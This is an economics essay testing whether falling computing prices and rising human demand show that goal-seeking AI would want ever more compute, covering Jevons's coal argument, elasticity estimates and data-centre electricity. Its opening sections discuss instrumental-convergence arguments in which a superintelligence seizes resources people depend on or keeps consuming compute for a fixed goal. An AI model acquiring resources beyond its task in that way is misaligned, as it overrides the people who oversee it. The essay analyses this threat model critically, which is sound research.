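# Human demand for cheaper computing as evidence about what goal-seeking machines would want

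## What is being claimed, and the economics needed to test it

Computation, or compute, is calculation done by machines, together with the hardware time it takes. Between 1945 and 2006 its cost fell more than a trillion-fold after inflation, according to figures by the economist William Nordhaus that the research group Epoch AI cites in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* (2025). People spent the savings on more computation. They put processors into offices, then into homes, phones, cars and light bulbs, and lately they have been filling data centres with chips that run artificial intelligence (AI).

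Some read this history as evidence that computation is so widely useful that any capable agent would keep finding uses for more of it, whatever its goal. Others attribute the history to people, who want many things and keep thinking of new ones. The two readings differ on whether the history is evidence about a machine that pursues a single goal and doesn't want consumer goods such as phones or light bulbs.

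### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference from people to machines goes like this:

1. Computing became enormously cheaper over about eighty years.
2. People responded by using far more of it, with no visible limit.
3. So computation is useful for almost any purpose.
4. So a capable machine would want ever more computation, whatever its final goal (the thing it pursues for its own sake).

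This argument is a reconstruction. Writers tend to hold one half of it or the other, and no prominent author seems to have argued all the way from step 1 to step 4.

The claim about human demand is common. *There Will Never Be Enough Compute*, by the newsletter writer mithils3, reviews famous predictions of how much computing the world could need and finds that demand exceeded every one. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model that it said had cost little to train, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI use would "skyrocket". Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) critiques his remark. *A Tour of the Jevons Paradox* (Blair Fix, 2024) extends the pattern from computers to industrial societies and then to all of life, but not to machines with goals of their own.

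The claim about machines developed separately, without evidence from computer sales. Dan Clemmensen (1996) wrote to a mailing list that a superintelligence might find its goals best served by "a maximal increase in its computing capacity", and that many goals would have this result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the best-known version in *The Superintelligent Will*, which treats resources as an instrumental goal, something an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom says people accumulate resources for comfort, convenience and above all status, but he warns against concluding that a machine without social rivals would settle for a modest amount. He argues from the structure of goals, so his argument would be unaffected if the human record turned out to be worthless as evidence.

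*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes closest to arguing explicitly from human demand for cheaper computing to what machines would want. It starts from the reader's own preferences. A diver with enough oxygen stops wanting more, but most people would take more wealth if it were easy to get, and a set of wants is insatiable if any one of them is. "So too with AIs", the page continues. This analogy from people to machines concerns resources in general and relies on introspection, not on eighty years of falling computing prices. Whether that price history adds any evidence is a separate question, which economics provides the tools to settle.

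### Coal

The relevant economics starts in the 1860s, when many people feared that Britain would run short of coal. Optimists replied that more efficient steam engines would make the supply last longer. The economist William Stanley Jevons called this "wholly a confusion of ideas" in *The Coal Question* (1865).

In Jevons's account, the coal a trade burns equals the number of works multiplied by the coal each one uses. Suppose a new furnace makes iron with less coal. Profits rise, capital flows in, the price of iron drops, customers buy more iron, and in time the extra furnaces burn more coal than the better design saves. Even if the iron trade does not burn more coal overall, cheaper iron will stimulate other trades that burn coal. Jevons reported that Scottish ironmasters had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third, and that their total coal use had then risen tenfold,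 so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. He did not claim that saving coal in household fires, about a third of consumption, would have the same effect, because most of the coal saved there would stay in the ground.

Two details in the book bear directly on computing. The first is what might be called latent use: a use already worth something to somebody, but not yet worth its price. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone ran it, and so, Jevons remarked, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." The steam plough of the 1860s was another latent use that needed a cheaper engine. The second detail, which gets less attention, is that Jevons thought each existing use of coal would become harder to expand, since nobody can go on doubling the length of the railways for ever. He called only the *new* applications "of an unlimited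 character", so on his account endless growth came from adding purposes.

British coal output kept rising for almost half a century after he wrote, peaking at 292 million tonnes in 1913 (Our World in Data, *The death of UK coal in five charts*, 2019). British demand for coal peaked later, at 221 million tonnes in 1956, and has since fallen by 99.6 per cent to its lowest level since about 1600 (Evans and Nam, *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low*, 2026). In 2025 British mines produced 120 thousand tonnes and power stations burned none (UK government, *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases*, 2026).

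Britain still had some 3.8 billion tonnes of coal that it could economically mine in 2024, according to the same official statistics. That is hard to reconcile with Fix's description of this decline as Jevons's last laugh, with the coal "all but gone". Oil, gas, nuclear power and wind replaced coal. Jevons had devoted a chapter to dismissing substitutes, and his chief mistake, according to Foster, Clark and York (2010) in *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*, was to equate industrial energy with coal. Demand for coal was derived, because people wanted motion, heat and light and bought coal only to help produce them. Demand for computation is derived in the same way. A century of growth with no visible limit can therefore end while the wants behind it are still growing, if something else serves them better. It is less clear what could replace computation, which may be more like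 energy in general than like coal.

### Elasticity, worked through

Jevons lacked a measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists now use the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in quantity bought for each one per cent fall in price. Textbooks often attach a minus sign, but only the size matters here. Economists call demand elastic when the figure exceeds one.

For large price changes, the percentages compound. If the elasticity *e* stays constant, a tenfold price fall multiplies the quantity bought by 10 to the power *e*. Spending is price times quantity, so the price fall multiplies spending by a tenth of that factor.

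| Elasticity | Use after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 of its old level |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

Use rises in every row. Even at an elasticity of 0.5, a chart of calculations performed would show a boom, although the firms selling them lost two thirds of their revenue. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects several real estimates for rented cloud computing, which fall on both sides of one, from about 0.5 to 1.2. It gives none for computing as a whole. Elasticity can also change as prices fall. It drops towards zero as buyers approach saturation, the point at which a further price cut adds little or no use.

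The same arithmetic applies to Jevons's case, where efficiency improves. Extra use that cancels part of the expected saving is called a rebound effect. Suppose an engine comes to need half as much coal for the same work, and coal is its only cost, so the price of the work also halves. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as much work and coal use falls by 29 per cent instead of 50, so the rebound cancels about two fifths of the expected saving. If the elasticity is above one, total coal use rises, which is called the Jevons effect. The elasticity must be higher for this to happen when fuel is only part of the cost. If coal is half the cost of the work, halving the coal needed cuts the price by only a quarter, and coal use rises only if the elasticity exceeds about 2.4.

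Writers on AI often treat the rebound effect and Jevons' paradox as the same thing. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, introduces the rebound effect as "also known as Jevons' Paradox", and *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) does much the same. Some rebound occurs whenever buyers respond to price, but Jevons' paradox requires a rebound large enough to raise total use. Epoch AI notes that most studies of modern energy markets find a smaller rebound than that. Drivers of more efficient cars mostly save money, while more efficient use of water has often led people to use more of it.

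The effect of cheaper computing also depends on whether hardware or software improved. Better chips lower the price of a calculation, so the amount of calculation rises if the elasticity of demand is anything above zero. Better software reduces the calculation needed for each result, so, as with Jevons's coal, total use rises only if demand for results is elastic, meaning its elasticity is above one. Growth in computing after a software advance is therefore stronger evidence of appetite than growth after a hardware advance. Epoch AI estimated that software advances reduce the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard about threefold each year.

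### Three claims that people run together

The phrase "people want more computing as it gets cheaper" can mean at least three things:

- (A) Use rises as cost falls.
- (B) Spending rises as cost falls.
- (C) The share of all resources given to computing rises without limit.

Claim A requires an elasticity above zero, which is true of nearly all goods. Claim B requires an elasticity above one. Claim C requires it to stay above one for ever, which is a demanding condition. Suppose a buyer with a fixed income spends 1 per cent of it on computing, and the elasticity stays at 1.5. After a hundredfold fall in price, the buyer spends 10 per cent of their income on computing. After a ten-thousandfold fall, they spend all of it. The price of computing has fallen by far more than that, and people still spend money on other things, so the elasticity cannot have stayed that high throughout.

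The broad history is consistent with this. Epoch AI reports that computers' share of the American economy rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent by 2000, then declined for years. It still expects AI to push the share far higher, conceivably towards the roughly 60 per cent that now goes to wages. That forecast is based on the prospect of AI replacing workers, not on the earlier trend.

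Step 4 of the argument needs something like C, because the worry about a machine that "wants ever more computation" is that it would turn an ever larger part of what it can reach into computers. There is plenty of evidence for A, but it falls far short of establishing C.

### Why a growth curve is not a demand curve

A demand curve describes how much people would buy at each price if nothing else changed, but in historical data other things change too. Jevons saw this in his own figures. British coal use had grown more than eightfold since 1800, but the population had doubled, so use per head had grown about fourfold. Even that rise reflects richer customers as well as cheaper coal.

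Much of the growth in computing use could come from rising incomes rather than falling prices. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a modelling study, assumes a price elasticity for AI computing of only 0.2 to 0.7, but an income elasticity (the same measure, applied to a rise in income) of 1.6 to 2.0. These values are borrowed from comparable services, not measured. With an income elasticity of 1.8, doubling incomes would raise use 3.5-fold, slightly more than a tenfold price cut would at a price elasticity of 0.5.

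Improvements in product quality also make demand for computation hard to measure. APNIC's *The Jevons Paradox and Internet centrality* (2025), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, estimates that the iPhone 16 performs well over a hundred times better than the first iPhone. The quality-adjusted price, meaning the price of a fixed level of performance, therefore fell steeply. But Apple did not offer the old performance at a hundredth of the old price, so nobody can know how many customers would have preferred that. Someone who simply replaced an old phone with a new one appears in the data as demanding a hundred times as much computation.

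The same post suggests that the largest technology firms may be building AI data centres to pre-empt competitors, before users have asked for the capacity. If so, part of the recent growth reflects rivalry among sellers rather than demand from users. The post offers this as a suspicion and does not measure it.

Fix's article overlooks all this. Fix plots efficiency against energy use, finds that both rose, and concludes that the first caused the second. The most striking case is Bitcoin, a digital currency whose miners earn new coins by performing vast numbers of calculations. Between 2010 and 2024 their chips became about a million times more efficient, and their electricity use rose about a million-fold. But the price of one bitcoin also rose over those years, from well under a dollar to tens of thousands of dollars. Miners would have spent heavily to win coins at that price even with inefficient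 chips. Causation can also run the other way, because a large market pays for the research that makes the next chip cheaper. Sorrell (2009), in *Jevons' Paradox revisited*, a review of the energy evidence, calls the paradox "extremely difficult to test empirically", and it is no easier to test in computing.

### Two explanations, and where they disagree

Even if, after these corrections, much of the growth is a response to price, two explanations remain possible.

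On one view, computation helps with nearly any goal. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence* quotes the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that computation and physical action both need resources, so having more resources helps with almost any goal. Human demand for computing is then one instance of a general rule, and a machine's demand would be another. On the other view, demand grows because human wants are open-ended. Palladium's *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation* argues that if people ever had more computing than they knew what to do with, they would be short of ideas. Jevons's remark about new applications also fits this view.

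Both views predict that humanity's total use of computing will grow as it gets cheaper. They differ on what happens when computing is used for a single, fixed goal. If computation is useful for any goal, use should keep growing as the price falls. If new wants drive the growth, use should grow for a while and then level off, because a fixed goal adds no new wants.

Defenders of the first view argue that even a goal that looks easy to finish can keep a machine using resources. Muehlhauser and Bostrom say in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a superintelligence trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, then an open problem in mathematics, would want the resources people depend on. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants exactly 32 paperclips, makes them, and then keeps checking that it counted correctly. The *If Anyone Builds It* companion page describes a machine that wants a car painted red and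 spends its surplus resources on making sure the car is red and guarding it.

How much computing such a machine would buy depends on how quickly the benefit from each added unit of computation diminishes. Suppose it buys until the next unit is no longer worth its price. If every doubling of computation brings the same benefit, the elasticity is exactly one, so use grows without limit as prices fall while spending stays the same. If every doubling halves the remaining error, and the harm from an error is proportional to its size, the elasticity is 0.5 and spending shrinks as prices fall. The paperclip checker's demand responds even less to price, because if each check removes half the remaining doubt, making checks ten times cheaper justifies only three or four more of them.

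So a fixed goal can satisfy claim A indefinitely without ever satisfying B. There are two exceptions. One is a machine with a goal for which the benefit of more computing never tails off, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. The other is a machine that gives up nothing by computing more. Bostrom explicitly says that the machine in his paperclip case keeps checking only while it has nothing better to do with the resources. Human buyers have always had to give something up for their computers, so their spending on a purpose that stays the same is a better guide to a machine with a fixed goal than the total number of calculations the world performs.

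## Computers from 1950 to the cloud: how much more people bought as prices fell

Economists have better records of what a calculation cost than of what people used it for. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) tracks that cost from clerks working with pencils to the desktop computers of 2006.

### The price of a calculation since 1850

Nordhaus measured computing power relative to hand calculation. One unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. He collected speeds and prices for 253 devices and calculated the hourly cost of each by adding 10 per cent interest a year, 10 per cent depreciation and the operating costs, then dividing the total by 2,000 hours of use. Dividing that hourly cost by the machine's speed gives the price of a standard operation.

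The machines are hard to compare because they did different work. Until the Second World War nearly all commercial machines could only add, so Nordhaus compared them by how fast they added. For the next three decades he used a formula that also included memory, word length and the time needed to move data in and out. For recent machines he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as compressing files, playing chess and recognising faces. He joined these measures end to end, so large errors could build up over a trillion-fold change. To check the resulting index, a colleague had an ordinary Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion in the index.

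Between 1850 and 2006, computing performance improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the measure. Raw speed rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, the inflation-adjusted price of computing fell by a factor of about 7 trillion, and the price relative to an hour's wages fell by a factor of about 73 trillion. Nearly all of this came after the Second World War. The best pre-war machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, and Nordhaus used a statistical test to date the break in the trend to about 1944. From then on, the price fell by roughly 36 per cent a year in the first decade, 19 per cent in the slowest decade (1975 to 1985) and 52 per cent in the fastest (1985 to 1995).

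Other series, some of which share data with his, look similar. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several and found that computing had become ten times cheaper about every five years since the 1940s, or about every eight years for floating-point arithmetic, the kind scientific work mostly uses.

The fall has since slowed. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 using prices for central processors, the general-purpose chips in most computers. Costs fell by about 36 per cent a year from 2000 to 2005, by 19 per cent a year over the next decade and by only 3 per cent a year after 2015. The last figure is an average of four benchmarks that gave different results. The cost of whole-number work that can be split into many parallel jobs still fell by about 11 per cent a year, while the cost of single jobs in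 floating-point arithmetic rose by about 15 per cent a year.

Graphics chips, which manufacturers designed for video and AI developers now use heavily, kept getting cheaper by about 17 per cent a year. The size of the overall slowdown therefore depends on how quickly users switched to them, which Coyle and Hampton had to assume. The overall cost of computing fell by about 17 per cent a year after 2015 if graphics chips did half of all computing by 2022, and by about 4 per cent a year if they did 5 per cent of it.

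Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI, along with pandemic shortages, may have helped push up the cost of floating-point work. This makes it harder to infer demand from this history, because when buyers bid prices up, price and use rise together. They also note that the computing needed to train AI models was growing at an accelerating pace in these years. A slowing fall in price cannot explain that acceleration, which more likely happened because people had found a new purpose for computing.

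### Estimates of the response

Gregory Chow began the economic study of computers with *Technological Change and the Demand for Computers* (1967). To study how buyers responded to price, he needed to compare prices between 1955 and 1965 even though the machines had changed. He related each model's cost to its multiplication time, memory size and access time and, as Nordhaus describes, used the results to estimate how prices had changed over the decade. Most later estimates of demand use a quality-adjusted price of this kind.

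*Dynamic Price Elasticity and the Diffusion of Mainframe Computing* (Tam, 1996) examines American organisations' purchases of mainframes, the large central computers of the period, from 1955 to 1984. In its model, a new product spreads both because it gets cheaper and because adoption speeds up as the product becomes established. Price mattered a good deal, but the organisations' collective price elasticity changed over the mainframe's life. This makes it risky to project an elasticity from one decade over the next five.

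Other researchers estimated demand to work out how much buyers gained. Brynjolfsson (1994), in *Some Estimates of the Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare*, used American government data on business spending on hardware to measure the area under the demand curve and above the price, which is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they did pay. Four versions of the calculation put this gain at $50 billion to $70 billion for 1987, about three times what the producers received. The journal version, *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* (1996), adds that computing raised economic growth by about 0.3 per cent a year.

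If demand has a constant elasticity *e* above one, the surplus, which is the area under the demand curve and above the price, equals spending divided by *e* − 1. A surplus of three times spending then corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.33. This estimate is rough because it extends the curve to prices that nobody ever faced.

Bayoumi and Haacker (2002), in *It's Not What You Make, It's How You Use IT*, compared 41 countries from 1992 to 1999. For each kind of equipment they fitted an equation of this form:

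ln(quantity per head) = country term − *e* × ln(relative price) + *y* × ln(income per head) + year term

Here *e* is the price elasticity and *y* the income elasticity. For computer hardware *e* was 1.3, and for telecommunications equipment it was 0.9. The income elasticities were between 1.2 and 1.8, so demand grew faster than income even at constant prices. In a smaller group of 18 countries with better data, the estimate for hardware was 1.1, and separate estimates for the United States and France were 1.5 to 1.8.

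The most recent estimates concern the cloud, where customers rent virtual machines (shares of a physical computer) by the hour. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya (2016), in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, found that demand for public cloud services was modestly elastic, with an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013, while demand for servers, whether bought or rented outright, was extremely inelastic. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* collects later estimates for the cloud, which are lower. Jin, Peng and Wang (2026) estimated average elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, with only one category of large customers slightly above one. Brand, Castillo, Lohani and Musolff (2025) estimated about 0.5 in a market where customers choose between guaranteed machines and cheaper ones that the provider can take back.

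| Market and period | Price elasticity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US mainframes, 1955–84 | changes over time | Tam |
| US business hardware, 1987 | about 1.3, inferred from the surplus | Brynjolfsson |
| Computer hardware, 41 countries, 1992–99 | 1.3 (1.1 to 1.8 in other samples) | Bayoumi and Haacker |
| Telecoms equipment, same countries and years | 0.9 | Bayoumi and Haacker |
| Amazon cloud rental, 2013 | 1.2 | Jiang and colleagues |
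| Cloud virtual machines, 2026 study | 0.63 to 0.94 | *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* |
| Guaranteed and interruptible cloud machines, 2025 study | about 0.5 | *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new demand. Many firms still ran their own servers in 2013, so when Amazon cut its prices, some of the extra business will have been work moved from those servers. That shift makes demand for the cloud elastic without increasing the total amount of computing. It would also fit with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that server buyers barely responded to price.

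Demand also takes time to respond to prices, because a customer with a working system has little reason to rebuild it over a small price cut. Jin (2026), in *Sticky Consumers and Cloud Welfare*, studied customers who could have made about the easiest switch possible, to another product in the same series, from the same provider and in the same data centre. Many didn't switch, mainly because of frictions inside their own organisations. Estimates based on existing cloud customers reflect this inertia, so they are a poor guide to what the same firms would do over ten years. They also leave out firms that nobody has founded yet because computing is still too expensive for their products.

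Bayoumi and Haacker's equation has a different problem. Its year term absorbs whatever happened to all countries at once, including the worldwide fall in computer prices. Their prices for other countries are American prices converted at the exchange rate, so most of the price variation that remains comes from currencies and general inflation. The 1.3 therefore mainly reflects how computer purchases changed when, say, the Australian dollar fell, and is much weaker evidence of how buyers responded to decades of cheaper chips. If sellers kept their local prices steady when a currency moved, the method would record a price change that buyers never saw, which would pull the estimate towards one. The separate American and French estimates drop the year term and so do use the long price fall. But they also attribute to price or income every other reason for the growth, including the fact that a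 networked computer becomes more useful as more people have one.

Estimates of how much more computing people bought as prices fell depend on which price index is used. The official American index for computers and peripherals fell by about 17 per cent a year from 1969 to 2004. Nordhaus estimates that the price of computing power fell by about 40 per cent a year over almost the same period. He tracked the cost of doing a task, while the official statisticians tracked the prices of components. The price of a computer also covers more than its processor, which accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop in late 2005.

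Suppose that spending on computers grows by 5 per cent a year and that falling prices are the only cause. The elasticity is then about 1.3 using the official price index and about 1.1 using Nordhaus's, which shows a much steeper fall in price for the same growth in spending. With either index, the estimate is above one because spending rises as prices fall. But the choice of index affects how far above one it is, and small differences there matter a great deal over half a century.

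Despite these faults, the estimates follow a rough pattern. The low ones come mostly from customers whose work was already settled, and the high ones from periods when new kinds of buyers and uses were appearing. Jevons made the same distinction between existing and new uses of coal, but the studies differ in too many other ways to test his idea properly.

### What people did with the extra computing

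People also found more uses for computing as its price fell. Herman Hollerith's tabulator, which the American government used for the 1890 census, only counted people in categories. Clerks used the first office calculators to add up ledgers. People first used electronic computers to calculate shell trajectories, design atomic weapons and forecast the weather. Large firms then used them for routine accounts and payrolls.

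In the 1970s the growth came from new uses of computers. Greenstein (1996), in *From Superminis to Supercomputers*, argues that falling prices account for only part of what mainframe buyers gained between 1968 and 1981. Larger memories and faster processors let many people share one machine and query a central database at once. Banks, insurers and other large organisations used these capabilities to build new inventory and reservation systems. Two machines of half the size couldn't have done the same job, so it is hard to describe such a purchase as more of the old product at a lower price.

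Personal computers let people use spreadsheets and word processors at their own desks. The web came next, and then games and video, which needed the graphics chips that machine-learning researchers began using in about 2010. Smartphones let people carry a computer with them. Coyle and Hampton report that by 2020, 53 per cent of British businesses were buying some kind of cloud service.

The older uses of computers continued, but several stopped needing more computing power. Payroll is the clearest case. The Dell that Nordhaus's colleague tested performed about 3 billion additions a second. At a thousand additions per payslip, that one desktop computer could do the sums for a whole workforce of 150 million in under a minute. Making it a thousand times faster would not create more payroll work, because the amount of work depends on how many people have jobs. Similarly, a spreadsheet that already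 recalculates almost instantly needs no more computing power until its user thinks of something bigger to put in it. Playing a film at a given resolution also takes a fixed amount of computing.

Greenstein describes how general-purpose minicomputers became good enough during the 1970s to do small tasks that had once needed a mainframe, and many customers with small tasks bought them. These customers chose a cheaper machine over more computing power. Growth in the total amount of computing bought therefore depended on other uses for it. How firms and their customers came up with those uses is a separate question from how they responded to price.

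Nordhaus estimated the computing power available for each hour of American work at a thousandth of a unit in 1900, about one unit in the middle of the century and about a trillion units in 2005. He did not think this made anyone a trillion times better off, because the benefit of one more calculation probably fell along with its cost. By 2005 people had long since done the calculations that mattered most, and they were using processors for things no one would have paid a clerk to do. Computing kept growing despite these diminishing returns.

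### Computing's share of the economy

The growth of computing looks much smaller when measured in money. In Nordhaus's figures, computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1 per cent of the American capital stock (the value of the country's buildings and equipment) in 1945 to 2.3 per cent in 2000. In 1900, the share for calculating machines was perhaps a twentieth of the 1945 share.

Computers' share of capital rose 23-fold while the price of computing power fell about 70 billion-fold, going by his rates for each decade. If that share is a fair guide to spending, and falling prices caused the whole rise, the average price elasticity of demand over those 55 years was about 1.13. Higher incomes explain some of the rise, but not much. At an income elasticity of 1.5, even a fivefold growth in income would only about double the share.

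With the same prices, Bayoumi and Haacker's elasticity of 1.3 would have made computers' share of all capital grow about 1,800-fold, to an impossible 180 per cent by 2000. If prices fell at the slower official rate, an elasticity of 1.3 gives a 22-fold rise, almost exactly what happened. So the two elasticities may well describe the same buyers, but they cannot both be applied to the same price index. Projecting demand by combining the fastest-falling price series with the highest elasticity will give meaningless results.

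By the 1990s, Bayoumi and Haacker note, American investment in information technology had levelled off at a largely constant share of national income, while the equipment improved very quickly. Demand for computing and communications equipment in 2000 ranged from 2.4 per cent of national income in the United States to 0.4 per cent in India, although both countries bought on much the same world market. Demand evidently depended heavily on a country's wealth and on what its businesses could use computers for.

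Epoch AI reports that computers' share of the American economy declined after 2000, and part of that decline reflects a change in how people buy computing. Coyle and Hampton cite the economist Bart van Ark's finding that investment in hardware slowed even as prices kept falling rapidly, while investment in services increased. When a firm rents computing instead of buying computers, its provider buys the computers, but perhaps fewer of them. *The Rise of Cloud Computing* points out that cloud companies may keep their machines busier than their customers did, and would then need less equipment for the same amount of computing. Equipment sales therefore understate how much computing people use, though they are still a fair record of what people spent to get it.

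On this evidence, claim A, that use rises as cost falls, holds throughout. Claim B, that spending also rises, holds narrowly for the half century after 1945 but fails for hardware after 2000. The evidence does not support claim C. Americans in 2000 still put only a few per cent of their resources into computing, even after the steepest price fall Nordhaus could find for any good or service.

### Software that grew to fill the machines

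Some of the extra calculation did not give users better results. New versions of a program tend to need more memory and processing than the old ones, often for much the same job, and programmers call the excess bloat. Greenstein describes an early form of this cycle among mainframe owners. They upgraded their software and peripherals, the processor became the bottleneck, and they bought a bigger one, whose spare capacity led them to upgrade their software again.

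It is hard to say how much of the added computing power has gone to running heavier programs. Nordhaus provides partial evidence. Between 1992 and 2002, raw computing power per dollar rose about 490-fold, while performance per dollar on a magazine's tests of personal computers rose about 180-fold. Slow disks and other parts could explain a gap of that size even if programs had not become heavier. He also joined successive versions of the tests together, which removes the slowdown from moving to a heavier version of a program, so any performance users lost that way would be in addition to the gap.

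This demand can be called useful if the wasted operations bring some other benefit. Software written in a convenient high-level language may take many more operations than software an expert has tuned by hand, but it takes far less of the expert's time. With computing 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages, it makes sense to use more machine time to save human time. A customer who gets a program sooner, or with more features, benefits from the extra operations even though they did nothing for the document on the screen.

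Other excess capacity brings the buyer no benefit. Brand, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies*, examined how fully nearly 100,000 firms used more than a billion rented virtual machines. Some firms used their machines far more fully than others, year after year. Newcomers improved by 33 per cent in their first year and took four years to level off, which suggests that they had been paying for considerable idle capacity. Brynjolfsson's estimate of the buyers' gain assumes that what people pay reflects what the equipment is worth to them, and these findings cast some doubt on that assumption.

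In either case the user would have accepted the same result from fewer calculations, but didn't insist on fewer because calculations were cheap. This is a real response to price, and any agent might respond the same way if eliminating the wasted calculations would use more resources than running them. But a count of operations performed will therefore exaggerate how much people wanted what computing could do for them.

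## Data centres: when efficiency did and did not hold down electricity use

Jevons made his claim about coal. The equivalent question for computing is whether more efficient machines end up using more electricity in total. Researchers have studied this most closely in data centres, which are buildings that house servers (computers that run software for other computers).

### How the electricity adds up

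A data centre's electricity use is the product of three numbers:

electricity = computations × energy per computation × overhead ratio

The overhead ratio, called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the building's total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use, so it cannot fall below 1. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling and power conversion add 50% to the equipment's electricity use.

Total electricity use is the product of the three numbers, so it stays the same if computations rise sixfold and the product of the other two falls to a sixth. With the same fall, a larger rise in computations increases total use.

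Energy per computation depends on both the chips and how busy they are, because a server draws power even when idle. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, the latest in a series from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assume that an ordinary idle server draws at least 30 per cent of its maximum power. A server that draws 300 watts at full load and 90 watts when idle averages 111 watts if it is busy 10 per cent of the time. If it is busy half the time, it averages 195 watts but does five times the work, so each computation takes about a third of the energy.

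### Growth, then a plateau

American data centres roughly doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2005, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Chips were improving quickly in those years, but servers drew close to their maximum power even when idle, so each new machine added nearly its full load however little work it did. By 2006 the total was about 61 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1.5 per cent of the country's electricity. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, about what 96,000 American homes use in a year.

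The growth in data centres' electricity use then almost stopped. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that American data centres used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016, although the industry was providing far more services than a decade earlier.

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., *Science*, 2020) found the same thing worldwide. Koomey, a co-author, summarises the results in a blog post, *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Between 2010 and 2018, the electricity used by the world's data centres rose from 194 to 205 TWh, or about 6 per cent. Over the same years, the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) rose to 6.5 times its starting level. Internet traffic through data centres rose elevenfold and storage capacity 26-fold, but the number of physical servers rose by only 30 per cent.

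These figures can go into the equation above, with instances as a proxy for computations. Since the average PUE fell by a quarter, the equipment's own electricity use must have risen by about 40 per cent, with savings on cooling and other overhead offsetting most of the increase. The equipment's energy use per instance fell to a little over a fifth of its earlier level.

*How much energy do data centers really use?* (Masanet and Lei, 2020) describes three changes that held down data centres' electricity use. Manufacturers made servers and storage drives more efficient. Operators adopted virtualisation software, which lets one server run many separate applications, and by 2018 the average server hosted five times as many instances as in 2010. Companies also moved their software out of their own server rooms into large shared facilities with much better cooling. Shehabi and colleagues estimate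 that companies' internal data centres in the United States accounted for over 60 per cent of server electricity in 2014 but a little over 10 per cent by 2023.

The sixfold growth in output is only a rough figure because it counts compute instances, which are units of hosting. An instance in 2018 probably did more calculation than one in 2010 because it ran on a faster processor, but virtualisation also made it easy to create instances that did very little.

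### Doubts about the plateau

No one compiles official statistics on how much electricity the world's data centres use. Masanet's team and Berkeley Lab estimate it from server sales. They work out how many servers are still running, multiply by the power each one draws, and add overhead such as cooling. An error at any step affects the total.

The main objection is that other careful researchers have reached very different totals. *How much energy do data centers use?*, a web page by someone who co-wrote a 2022 review of 258 published estimates, says only two research groups had credible models of the whole world. For 2020, one model gave 196 TWh and the other 400 TWh. That gap is far bigger than the 6 per cent change Masanet's team reported over eight years. Masanet and Lei themselves say the data for China, where capacity was growing quickly, needed improvement.

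Even in the United States, where the data are better, Berkeley Lab first estimated that data centres used 70 TWh in 2014 and later lowered the figure to about 60, partly because its researchers had extrapolated the power draw of the largest servers to levels that no manufacturer ever reached. Since that revision cut the estimate for a single year by a seventh, a 6 per cent rise is within the margin of error, and the data can support only the conclusion that use was roughly flat.

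Another objection is that the estimates leave things out. The data centre total excludes phones, home computers, telecoms networks and the manufacture of equipment, and Berkeley Lab counts cryptocurrency mining separately. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a review that attributed 30 per cent of emissions from information and communication technology to producing and delivering the hardware.

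Masanet and Lei reply that the best-known studies showing a doubling since 2010 scaled up an older estimate in line with internet traffic or investment, rather than counting equipment. This method largely ignores gains in efficiency, which are what is in dispute. Koomey, in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, adds that for decades analysts have tended to overestimate how much energy information technology uses.

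That is a good answer to the extrapolations, but it doesn't rule out the rival estimate of 400 TWh. Later figures do seem to favour the lower estimate. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024. If they had already been using 400 TWh in 2020, their use barely grew over four years in which companies were installing AI servers as fast as they could get them. However, the IEA's figure is not an independent check. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the IEA's model extends Berkeley Lab's method to the rest of the world, and several of Masanet's co-authors also worked on the Berkeley Lab reports.

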